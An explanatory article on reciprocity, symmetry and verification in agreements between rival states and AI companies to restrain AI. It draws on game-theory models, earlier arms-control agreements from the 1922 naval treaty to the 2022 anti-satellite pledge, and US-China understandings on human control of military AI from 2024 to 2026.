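# Reciprocity and symmetry in agreements that restrain AI between rival states and companies

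## What reciprocity and symmetry mean in an agreement between rivals

In an agreement to restrain artificial intelligence (AI), competitors promise not to do something they otherwise could, such as field a weapon that picks its own targets or train a model above a certain size. The competitors may be states, above all the United States and China, or companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Reciprocity means that each party's restraint depends on the other's, and symmetry means that the parties carry the same burden. An agreement can have either one without the other, though politicians and executives tend to speak of them together.

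One common claim about such agreements is that rivals accept limits on AI only when the limits bind all of them equally. Another is that rivals accept only limits that spare their core programmes, meaning the weapons, models or research that each counts on for its advantage. Both claims have some support on the surface. In February 2026 the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments as facing a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible restrictions on military AI but do not want to limit themselves compared with adversaries, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI in military*. When the White House announced a US-China dialogue on "super intelligence" that September, with a channel for reporting incidents, the measures it chose spared both countries' core programmes. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around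 AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) points out that they would not restrain AI innovation in either country or change the balance of power between them.

Because both claims include the word "only", one counterexample would refute either as stated. An agreement that bound rivals unequally would refute the claim about equality, and one that cut into a core programme would refute the other. Each might still hold as a tendency.

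### Conditional and parallel restraint

Two rivals may observe the same limit for different reasons. Under conditional restraint, a party keeps the limit only while its rival keeps a matching one. Under parallel restraint, each party has its own reasons for the limit and would keep it even if the other did not.

Before ratifying the 1925 Geneva Gas Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas in war, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the protocol would no longer bind them if any one country failed to comply (Lamberth and Scharre, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*). Rivals can also restrain themselves conditionally without a treaty. Early in the Second World War, Hitler refrained from bombing British cities because he feared that Britain would bomb German ones. That restraint ended after German bombers strayed off target in August 1940 and hit central London by mistake.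 Britain then bombed Berlin, and the Blitz followed.

Parallel restraint is easiest to picture when a system threatens its own user. Two armies might each ban their drones from firing after losing contact with an operator, because each fears what its own drones would do. Neither army would lift its ban just because the other had.

Conditional and unconditional restraint look the same from outside until one side breaks the agreement. The record of breaches in war suggests that restraint is usually conditional. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Morrow found that domestic institutions make democracies somewhat slower to abandon a treaty their enemy has broken, but concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare".

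### The prisoner's dilemma, played once and played repeatedly

The prisoner's dilemma shows how a limit both sides want can still fail. Suppose states A and B each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back on some AI capability or race ahead with it. The numbers are A's payoffs, and B's are the same with the roles reversed.

| A's choice | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
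| Restrain | 2 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains a point by racing. It gets 3 instead of 2 if B restrains itself, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1, although both would have got 2 by restraining themselves. A promise does not change these payoffs, because states answer to no higher authority and, as Oye (1985) observes in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, cannot guarantee that they will keep their word.

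Repetition can alter the outcome. Let the two states face the same choice every year, and let each learn at the year's end what the other did. Each values a payoff next year at a fraction δ of the same payoff now. This weight on the future reflects both patience and the chance that the contest will continue at all. Each state restrains until the other breaches, and from then on it races for good, which game theorists call the grim strategy. If A keeps the agreement it gets 2 every year, a stream worth 2/(1 − δ). If A breaches, it gets 3 once and 1 in every later year, worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Compliance is at least as good as cheating when

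2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. The top of the fraction is what A gains in the year it cheats. The bottom is the drop from that year to the years of punishment. With δ at 0.9, compliance is worth 20 and a breach 12; with δ at 0.3, a breach is worth about 3.4 and compliance only 2.9.

That threshold assumes that B notices a breach within a year. If the breach stays hidden for two years, A collects the 3 twice before B responds, and the required weight on the future rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. If it stays hidden for four, the required weight is 0.84. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on the response window, the time a party has to discover a breach and answer it before the breach becomes decisive. If one secret burst of development would give A a lead that B could never answer, the threat of punishment would not deter A, because there would be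 no later rounds in which to carry it out.

The argument also requires that the contest have no known end. If both states know which year is the last, neither has a reason to restrain itself in that year. Neither then has a reason to restrain itself the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. The political scientist Robert Keohane, in *Reciprocity in international relations* (1986), notes that this result depends heavily on perfect information, and that a little uncertainty can make reciprocity rational even in a finite game.

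Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, could resemble the last round of a repeated game. In the 2026 RAND report *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon model two states that interact until AGI arrives, each able to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. As the states come to believe that AGI is close, they expect to have less time to punish violations. Eventually, the only effective deterrents are arrangements that tie what a state receives after AGI arrives to how it behaved before.

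### When restraint pays whatever the rival does

All of this follows from the payoffs, and the payoffs are open to dispute. Suppose that racing carries a large risk of an accident that would ruin the state that raced, and that a lead is worth little by comparison. A's table might then look like this:

| A's choice | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 2 |
| Race | 1 | 0 |

Now A does better by restraining in both columns, so its choice does not depend on B's, though it would still prefer that B restrain too. The result is parallel restraint that no threat of punishment is needed to sustain.

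Analysts disagree about which table describes AI. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. In Root's versions of the game, repeated play, decisive new weapons and the option of a pre-emptive strike all make the competition worse. Root finds conditions that could support cooperation only after adding shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Their position fits the table above, but it also fits a game in which each side does best by matching the other's choice to restrain itself or race. In that game, neither side is tempted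 to cheat on mutual restraint, but each still needs assurance about the other.

In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Andreas Kluth prefers the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the worst result is that neither swerves. The crash stands for extinction. In Chicken, a state that is certain its rival will race does best to give way, so the reckless rival benefits from the other's restraint without reciprocating. These models differ mostly on questions of fact, namely how much of the danger from racing falls on the racer and how much a lead is worth. Any model of a treaty to pause AI has to put numbers on both.

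### Exact exchange, loose exchange and equal burdens

The two-player game is an example of what Keohane calls specific reciprocity, in which particular partners exchange items of equivalent value, as when two states dismantle missiles one for one. Under diffuse reciprocity, the parties define equivalence less strictly, may treat their partners as a group, and rely on norms of obligation. A company relies on diffuse reciprocity when it publishes a safety technique expecting that others in the industry will some day publish theirs. Keohane took the idea from the sociologist Peter Blau, who contrasted economic exchange, where the parties specify the benefits precisely and need no trust, with the vaguer exchanges of social life.

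Exact exchange invites disputes over what counts as equal, and one retaliation can lead to another. Loose exchange lets a party benefit from everyone else's restraint while contributing little. The problem grows with the number of parties, because a company that resumes racing after one competitor cheats also punishes the competitors that kept their word.

Keohane's pair combines two features that *Who owes whom, how much, and when?* (2002) treats separately: whether the concessions are equal in value, and whether each depends on the other. The distinction matters for the claim about equality because a government might insist that its restraint end as soon as its rival's does, yet still accept terms that require it to give up more than its rival.

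A limit is equal in wording if the text places the same obligation on every party, and equal in effect if the obligation burdens every party about equally, given where each starts. Suppose one developer trains its largest model with 100 units of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity behind AI) and another uses 40. A cap of 50 units is equal in wording, but the leader must halve its compute while the follower still has room to grow. A freeze at current levels is also equal in wording, but it locks in the leader's advantage. If each developer halves its own use, the ratio between them stays the same, but the follower, now at 20, may have too little to compete. The parties must agree on what they are comparing before any formula can determine which of these limits is fair.

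Kühn and Williams (2024), in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, quote a US congressional commission's judgement that China will not join negotiations that "lock in U.S. or Russian advantages". Yet they recall the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives at the end of the Cold War, in which Washington and Moscow each announced unilateral, unequal cuts to short-range nuclear weapons. Rivals can evidently restrain themselves without matching terms, at least when the rivalry is already winding down.

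### What a record of compliance proves

If rivals kept an agreed limit on AI for ten years, their compliance might show very little about whether the agreement had succeeded. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explain why in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, a response to what they call the managerial school. Scholars in this school had found that states mostly obey treaties without any threat of punishment. They traced most breaches to vague texts, weak administration or changed circumstances, and recommended consultation and technical help over sanctions.

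Downs and colleagues reply with a story about school orchestras. A school board member finds that orchestras in her district make as few mistakes as those in a richer one, despite a 75 percent cut in rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that her orchestras switched to easier music. States likewise choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. A fair reading of compliance must therefore account for what Downs and colleagues call depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty moves states from what they would have done without it.

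In their model, deeper tariff cuts need longer punishment because they raise the temptation to cheat faster than they raise the benefits of the treaty. In one example, two states start with tariffs of 100 percent and give the future a weight of 0.95. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent then holds if a breach brings two periods of retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation supports a cut of no more than about 37 percent.

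The historical evidence mostly supports this. SALT II, a US-Soviet arms treaty of 1979, left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Most cuts in the chemicals that damage the ozone layer came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them. As commitments in world trade became deeper, governments also strengthened enforcement. The START treaty is harder to explain, because it cut nuclear warheads by 40 percent with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system whose behaviour would serve as the baseline no longer existed. They may well be right, but their answer also shows a weakness in their measure. Depth depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the agreement, and a defender of the theory can adjust that estimate.

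An AI agreement that calls for purely parallel restraint has a depth of zero, because each party would have behaved the same way without it. Such an agreement may still prevent misunderstandings, but perfect compliance with it is no evidence that the parties would honour a limit that went against their interests.

The claim that parties refuse to limit their core programmes also bears on which weapons have been controlled in the past. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. Most states have given up chemical weapons, while states with nuclear weapons have kept them even though they are far more terrible. But *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that gas has real military uses, if only because it forces enemy troops to fight in masks, and states have mostly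 refrained from using it anyway. Military value therefore makes a limit less likely but does not rule one out. The claim about core programmes also becomes circular if "core" is defined by what the parties refused to limit. To test it fairly, the core programmes should be identified first, from what each party was spending on and planning to rely on.

### Limits on behaviour and limits on capability

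A capability limit governs what a party may own, build or train. The New START treaty, for example, capped US and Russian long-range nuclear forces. A behavioural limit governs what a system or its operators may do. In 2024, for example, the United States and China affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which restricts conduct but not the size of either arsenal.

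Kühn and Williams favour behavioural arms control with China partly because it does not begin by seeking verifiable cuts, which Beijing rejects. They concede that it raises the problem of who decides which behaviour is responsible, and whose interests that decision serves. Counting weapons is also simpler than judging conduct. Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have generally held up better in war than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others. Behavioural limits on AI are usually rules of the second kind, since the same software may be lawful in one use and forbidden in another. They are therefore easier to reconcile with a core programme but harder to check.

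### Five questions for any agreement

Five questions apply these distinctions to a particular agreement.

1. **Whom does it bind?** A state or company outside the agreement can profit from the restraint of those inside it.
2. **Is it equal in wording, and is it equal in effect?** The answer to the second half requires knowing where each party started.
3. **What does it leave out?** The comparison is with each party's core programme, and with what each would have done anyway.
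4. **How does each party check the other?** Verification may rest on inspections, on intelligence or on nothing at all. Sytsma and Moon add that a government with no clear view of its own AI industry cannot prove its compliance to anyone else.
5. **What can the other side do after a breach?** The danger is breakout, a secret or sudden breach meant to gain a lead before the rival can answer. Downs and colleagues show that a deterrent need not mirror the offence or match the harm to the victim, so long as it costs the violator at least as much as the violation gained.

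## Earlier agreements on fleets, missiles, ships at sea, hacking and satellites

Rival governments limited each other's forces long before anyone considered limiting AI, and the outcomes of many of those agreements are known. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 restricted the weapons a state could own. Three other commitments restricted only conduct: the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the US and Soviet navies, a 2015 understanding between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping on commercial hacking, and a 2022 American pledge to stop destroying satellites in missile tests. All five bear on whether rivals insist on equal terms and protect their core programmes, and on what a government can do when the other side cheats.

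### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning more warships than their taxpayers wanted to fund. According to the U.S. Navy's history of the period, President Warren Harding saw political advantage in limiting arms. His secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, called a conference in Washington and opened it in November 1921 by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), half of them still under construction, if Britain and Japan also made cuts. The resulting treaty capped the total tonnage of each of five navies.

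| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

For the three largest navies this came to a ratio of 5:5:3, so the treaty's text itself set unequal limits. Japanese planners believed that a fleet 70 percent as large as the American one could defend the western Pacific but that one 60 percent as large could not. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed.

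Japan signed because an open race looked worse. The richer United States could have built a lead much larger than five to three. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, who led the delegation, reasoned that in return for limits on Japan, the Americans would have to shrink a fleet that threatened Japanese interests. Hughes also had an advantage in the negotiations because American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's cables and knew that Japan would settle for 60 percent.

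Japan also received something in exchange. In the treaty articles that HistoryCentral reproduces, the United States, the British Empire and Japan agreed to leave their fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific unchanged. The US Navy therefore could not turn Guam or the Philippines into a major fortress, and a fleet fights poorly thousands of miles from its dockyards. Britain and the United States also had more than one ocean to guard. In the waters that mattered most to Tokyo, the treaty was more equal in practice than its ratio.

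Battleships were the core programme of every large navy in 1921, so the treaty is a direct counterexample to the claim that rivals limit only what they can spare. But it left navies room to compete in other warships. As Burns (2019) notes, the treaty was less comprehensive on submarines, and in fact it set no ceiling on them. Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the US Navy, had argued against limiting American submarines because they would be most useful against island empires such as Britain and Japan. The treaty limited cruisers' guns to eight inches but did not limit the number of cruisers, and the powers were soon competing to build them.

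No inspectors checked any of this. Each government told the others when it laid down a new capital ship and how large the ship would be, and naval attachés watched the shipyards. A battleship took about three years to build and was hard to hide, so a power that caught a rival cheating had time to respond by building more of its own. That threat depended on the power's willingness to carry it out. Congress paid for so few ships in the 1920s that the US Navy stayed below the strength the treaty permitted, and Japanese officers could reasonably doubt that the United States would outbuild Japan.

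Many of those officers had found the ratio humiliating from the start. The London Naval Treaty of 1930, whose text appears in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, suspended the replacement of capital ships until the end of 1936. It also gave Japan parity in submarines and about 70 percent of the American tonnage in destroyers and light cruisers. The Japanese naval staff still opposed it, and later that year a nationalist shot the prime minister who had pushed it through. In 1934 Japan demanded full parity, failed to get it, and gave the two years' notice the Washington treaty required. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

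The unequal terms lasted almost fifteen years, while Japan's governments cared more about the savings than about the ratio. They failed once the navy and its allies could overrule such governments. The treaty allowed Japan to withdraw lawfully, so it did not need to cheat on the battleship limits to escape them. The other powers could respond only by building again, as they would have done after a breach.

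### The INF Treaty

The INF Treaty imposed the same duty on the United States and the Soviet Union but required the Soviet Union to give up far more weapons. Both countries promised to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and never to make more. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The gap in warheads was even wider, because the main Soviet missile, the SS-20, carried three warheads and each American missile carried one.

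Moscow was willing to give up more than two missiles for every American one in large part because of geography. From their usual bases, Soviet SS-20s could hit Western Europe but not the United States, while the Pershing II missiles that American forces began to station in West Germany in 1983 could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Counting missiles therefore understated what the Soviet Union gained. Mikhail Gorbachev also wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West.

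Ronald Reagan had proposed the same "zero option" in 1981, when the United States had no such missiles in Europe, and the Soviet government had refused to trade real weapons for planned ones. It agreed only after the American missiles had arrived. The American negotiator Gottemoeller writes in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* that "sometimes the weapons have to be built before they can be reduced". This could make it harder to stop a technology before it spreads, because the side that is behind may have to catch up before it has anything to offer.

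The treaty abolished a class of weapons on which both alliances had spent heavily, but both countries kept their larger programmes, including intercontinental missiles. Missiles launched from ships and aircraft, where the United States was strong, remained legal, and so did the British and French nuclear forces. Both superpowers could still strike most of the same targets with other weapons.

Inspectors watched the destruction, visited missile bases at short notice, and kept a permanent post outside one factory in each country. Those inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had scheduled. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violations, chiefly over missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles. By then neither side had inspectors who could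 settle the dispute.

The United States spent five years on protests and meetings before it withdrew from the INF Treaty in August 2019. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) lists the withdrawal among several recent collapses in arms control. Sixteen days later, the US military tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have forbidden. Responding in kind was therefore technically easy, but the United States could not do so without ending the treaty. American officials also wanted to leave because China, which had never joined, had built a large force of missiles in the forbidden range, and no Russian concession could have changed that.

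### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making close passes at the American aircraft carrier USS Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, and everyone aboard the bomber died. For nearly a decade, Soviet and American ships had bumped each other on purpose and aircraft had staged mock attacks (Pedrozo 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. Naval staffs then worked out an agreement in two nine-day sessions, well away from politics, according to Smith in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*.

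The rules targeted the specific ways the two fleets had been provoking each other. Ships had to stay clear of one another and could not manoeuvre in ways that disrupted the other side's formations or carrier flight operations. A ship keeping another under surveillance had to stay at a safe distance. Crews could not aim guns or missile launchers at the other side in a mock attack, launch objects towards passing ships, or shine searchlights onto a ship's bridge. Pilots could not perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to civilian vessels. The Federation of American Scientists notes in its summary that none of these rules limited the size or weaponry of either fleet.

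Both navies accepted identical duties, but each also got something it wanted. According to the historian Richard Moss (2018), writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, the Soviet side wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, but the American side refused and insisted on general rules of safe conduct. The Soviet negotiators gave way in return for a promise that the subject could come up again. Pedrozo notes that the agreement gave the Soviet navy a relationship with its American counterpart that the Soviet army did not have, and raised the navy's prestige in a country that others had always seen as a land power.

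The agreement's largest gap is that it applies to submarines only when they are on the surface. Smith writes that the United States insisted on leaving out rules for encounters between submarines. American submarines were quieter than Soviet ones and routinely trailed them, so rules on safe distance would have restricted one of the US Navy's main advantages. Russian diplomats later proposed a separate agreement to prevent dangerous submarine incidents. American officials declined and renewed an earlier offer of contacts between the two submarine services, a Navy spokeswoman told Inside Defense. This evidence fits the claim about core programmes well, since the United States accepted rules for ships that everyone could see but refused them for submerged submarines, where secrecy gave it a lead.

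Even so, the agreement changed what the two navies did. Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years, and he has no motive to overstate the agreement's effect, since his article argues against signing a similar one with China. In 1973 nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Yom Kippur War without a serious clash. Better relations in general probably account for some of this. The strongest sign of restraint is that both sides gave up particular habits. John Lehman, Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1983 that some forms of Soviet harassment stopped after American officers raised them at the annual review, and that the US Navy had changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers after Soviet complaints.

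The navies also use that annual review to check each other's compliance. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), a standing instruction to the fleet, requires a crew that suspects a violation to report it promptly and file a detailed account within 15 working days. Video is the best evidence, ideally with part of the filming ship in the foreground to show perspective. The navy may raise the incident with the Russian naval attaché, but the instruction forbids officers to call such an exchange a diplomatic protest. Crews must document alleged American violations as well as Russian ones.

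In April 1980, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the United States counted eight Soviet violations of the Incidents at Sea agreement against the USS Harlan County, a landing ship observing Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review due in Moscow that May. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets might treat a postponement as a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review existed to deal with violations like these. Cifrino's argument prevailed, according to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022). The Americans went to Moscow, raised the incidents, and showed their displeasure by declining the lavish entertainment outside the capital.

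Responding in kind would have meant harassing a Soviet ship, which would have brought back the danger the rules were meant to remove. The navies could respond more mildly, by reporting each violation, because a dangerous pass was over in minutes and no single violation gave either side a lasting advantage.

The milder response works only while the parties keep meeting. Moss notes breaks of several years in the reviews, and the old argument about distances continues. In February 2017 a Russian attack jet flew within 200 yards of the destroyer USS Porter at more than 500 knots. Because the agreement sets no minimum distance, the two navies could argue over whether such a flight broke the rules. Contacts between the US and Chinese militaries have been more fragile. The two countries have held talks on maritime safety since 1998, but the South China Morning Post reported that these lapsed in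 2022 over American dealings with Taiwan and later resumed.

Pedrozo's main objection to a US-China version of the 1972 agreement is that an agreement between navies would not have covered most of the Chinese vessels that harassed American ships between 2005 and 2009, because they belonged to civilian agencies. The two governments also disagree about military surveillance off China's coast. Washington considers it lawful and Beijing considers it a threat, so rules for doing it safely would settle the question in Washington's favour. The two countries nevertheless signed a memorandum on air and sea encounters in 2014, which borrowed the 1972 agreement's ban on mock attacks, according to a separate article from the U.S. Naval Institute.

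### The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Obama and Xi announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets and other intellectual property by hacking in order to give its companies a commercial advantage. The understanding covered only theft for that purpose, so a government could still break into a rival's ministries, weapons laboratories or even companies to gather intelligence. It would not have forbidden the breach that American officials had discovered earlier that year, in which hackers they believed to be Chinese took personnel records on more than 21 million people from a federal agency.

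The wording was the same for both countries, but the burden fell almost entirely on China. American officials had long maintained that US agencies spied for national security and did not pass stolen secrets to American firms. If that was true, the United States did not have to change anything, while China had promised to give up a practice its companies found useful.

Xi had reasons to agree anyway. In 2014 the US Justice Department had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In the weeks before Xi's visit, the White House signaled that it was preparing sanctions on Chinese firms that had profited from stolen secrets. China was thus trading restraint in hacking for relief from legal and economic pressure.

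The best-known measure of what followed came from the American security company FireEye in June 2016. FireEye examined 262 intrusions by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China, and found that activity had fallen from about 60 intrusions a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents spoke. FireEye linked it to Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military, public exposure of Chinese hacking and the American government's response, and treated the understanding as one influence among several. The count also excludes undetected intrusions, and some of the drop may reflect hackers becoming more careful and more selective.

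The United States and China set up regular ministerial talks and a hotline, but otherwise each government relied on its own intelligence and on private firms like FireEye to verify compliance. Proving a breach meant showing who had broken in and what the stolen files were for, and both were hard to establish. By 2018 American officials were saying openly that China had resumed hacking for commercial gain. That December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a long campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and officials said that it violated the 2015 commitment. China denied the charges.

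The United States could not answer this breach in kind without starting to steal for its own companies, which it said it did not do and which many American firms would not have wanted. Instead, it indicted hackers and cited hacking among its grounds for the tariffs of 2018. The indicted men stayed in China, where the United States could not arrest them. The tariffs imposed a cost, but they served so many other purposes that Beijing could not expect Washington to lift them if the hacking stopped. This made them a weaker deterrent than a penalty China could have ended by changing its behavior.

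### The anti-satellite test pledge

In November 2021 Russia fired a missile at one of its own dead satellites, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. Astronauts aboard the International Space Station, including two Russians, sheltered in their spacecraft in case debris hit the station. In April 2022 US Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of missiles launched directly at satellites.

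Harris did not make the pledge conditional on what Russia or China did, and the United States gave up little. It had already shown that it could hit a satellite, most recently in 2008, and it kept the type of interceptor it had used. The pledge did not cover jamming, lasers, weapons placed in orbit, tests in which a missile deliberately misses, or attacks on satellites in war. The United States also had good reason to refrain even if other countries tested, because it relied on satellites more than any of them and debris from repeated tests in low orbits would have hurt it most.

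More than 30 other governments made the same pledge over the next two years, including Canada, Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea and France. Most were American allies, and none had destroyed a satellite with a missile. Of the four countries that had, only the United States made the pledge. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the commitment, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and India, which had tested in 2019, abstained.

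Russia and China objected that the resolution banned only one kind of test. A state that had finished testing could still make, deploy and use the weapons, they argued, while latecomers would lose the chance to catch up. They preferred their own draft treaty, which would ban weapons in space and the use of force against satellites. The United States answered that the draft had no means of verification and would let states keep building ground-based anti-satellite missiles like the one Russia had just fired. Each side backed the limit that restricted it less, although the Russian and Chinese criticism of the American proposal was accurate but incomplete.

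A breach of the pledge would be easy to detect because radars in several countries track debris. Responding with another test would create more debris and endanger the responder's own satellites. The pledge is therefore about as close to pure parallel restraint as an arms commitment gets. It also had a precedent in the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union showed restraint in deploying anti-satellite weapons. Lamberth and Scharre cite this as an example of a tacit understanding without a formal agreement.

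McNamara recommends moving first in this way for AI. He draws on the Cold War idea of Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction, in which one power takes a voluntary first step and keeps pressing others to match it. He thinks the European Union is the most likely to go first, because it cares less about military advantage than the United States or China and would gain from slowing a race in which it is behind. The satellite pledge suggests a difficulty with this, since governments with nothing to give up followed quickly but the rivals whose tests had caused the problem did not.

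### Behavioural arms control and its critics

Kühn and Williams argue for behavioural arms control because the older kind has decayed. By 2023 Russia and the United States had suspended, abandoned or hollowed out almost every arms treaty between them, and party divisions in Congress made it hard for any American president to conclude a new one. AI adds a further problem because software with both civilian and military uses is hard to count and cap.

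Their alternative is informal, relying on joint or unilateral declarations that need no ratification. It sets standards of responsible behaviour, above all that states avoid acts likely to start a nuclear war by mistake. It also covers many kinds of weapon and many countries, so that China and states outside the great-power rivalry can take part. Examples include promises not to attack early-warning satellites or the computer systems that control nuclear weapons, and a US-Chinese pledge not to test weapons that travel part of the way round the Earth in orbit before striking. Kühn and Williams hope such steps will preserve habits of cooperation until formal limits become possible again.

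Some evidence suggests that modest agreements last. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, find that bilateral deals to announce missile launches in advance have lasted, while broad and intrusive systems often fail because the parties lack shared security interests. Russia has such deals with the United States and China. But announcing a launch requires a state to give up very little, so the argument of Downs and colleagues about easy treaties applies here.

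The main objection to rules on conduct is that they restrict states only where states don't need freedom to act. The Incidents at Sea Agreement left out submarines, the hacking understanding left out espionage for national security, and the satellite pledge left out the missiles themselves. Kühn and Williams partly anticipate this objection by insisting that behavioural measures must impose meaningful constraints and not be merely symbolic. They also acknowledge research suggesting that powerful states favour informal arrangements because these constrain them less. They answer that Washington wants the support of countries such as India, South Africa and Brazil, which gives those countries leverage to influence what counts as responsible behaviour.

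The objection is right about core programmes but too sweeping about everything else. Harassment at sea was useful to the fleets that practised it, because it disrupted flight operations and tested the other side's reactions. Both navies cut back on it because it could also have killed their own crews or started a war. Commercial hacking was even more useful to China and posed no comparable danger to it, and the United States later accused China of breaking the rule against it. A rule on conduct seems to need more than a small sacrifice from the states that obey it, and it holds best when the forbidden act endangers the state that commits it.

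It is less certain that such rules lead to limits on weapons. Kühn and Williams describe them as a possible bridge to formal arms control, but the best-known example, the Incidents at Sea Agreement, did not prepare the way for limits on missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in May 1972 at the same Moscow summit as their first agreements limiting strategic missiles and missile defences, and negotiations on those weapons had begun in 1969, two years before the navies' talks.

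## The US-China understandings on human control, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China have no treaty on military AI. Their presidents have reached a few understandings about conduct, none of which caps the weapons, models or chips either country may have. The first, in November 2024, concerned the decision to use nuclear weapons. The latest, in November 2026, extends to all major military operations, at least according to the US Treasury secretary, speaking on television.

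### From Lima to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, in November 2024 and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their written accounts of the meeting, but neither defined human control or proposed a way to check it. In July 2026 Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still counted this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. An official dialogue that opened in Geneva in May 2024 did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

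Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to talks between the governments, but neither side announced any limit on AI.

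Xi's return visit to Washington in September produced more detail, and each government published a list of results. Both lists include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The first session had already taken place during trade negotiations that week, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent leads the dialogue for the United States and Vice Premier He Lifeng leads it for China, and both are also in charge of tariffs.

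The two lists differ in terminology. The White House fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), says the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) uses "AI" throughout. According to Mint, China's foreign ministry later said it respected the American wording but did not confirm that Xi had adopted it. A separate Chinese account of the talks added that AI must stay under human control, a statement the White House fact sheet does not include.

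Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (The Straits Times). *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump told journalists he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails".

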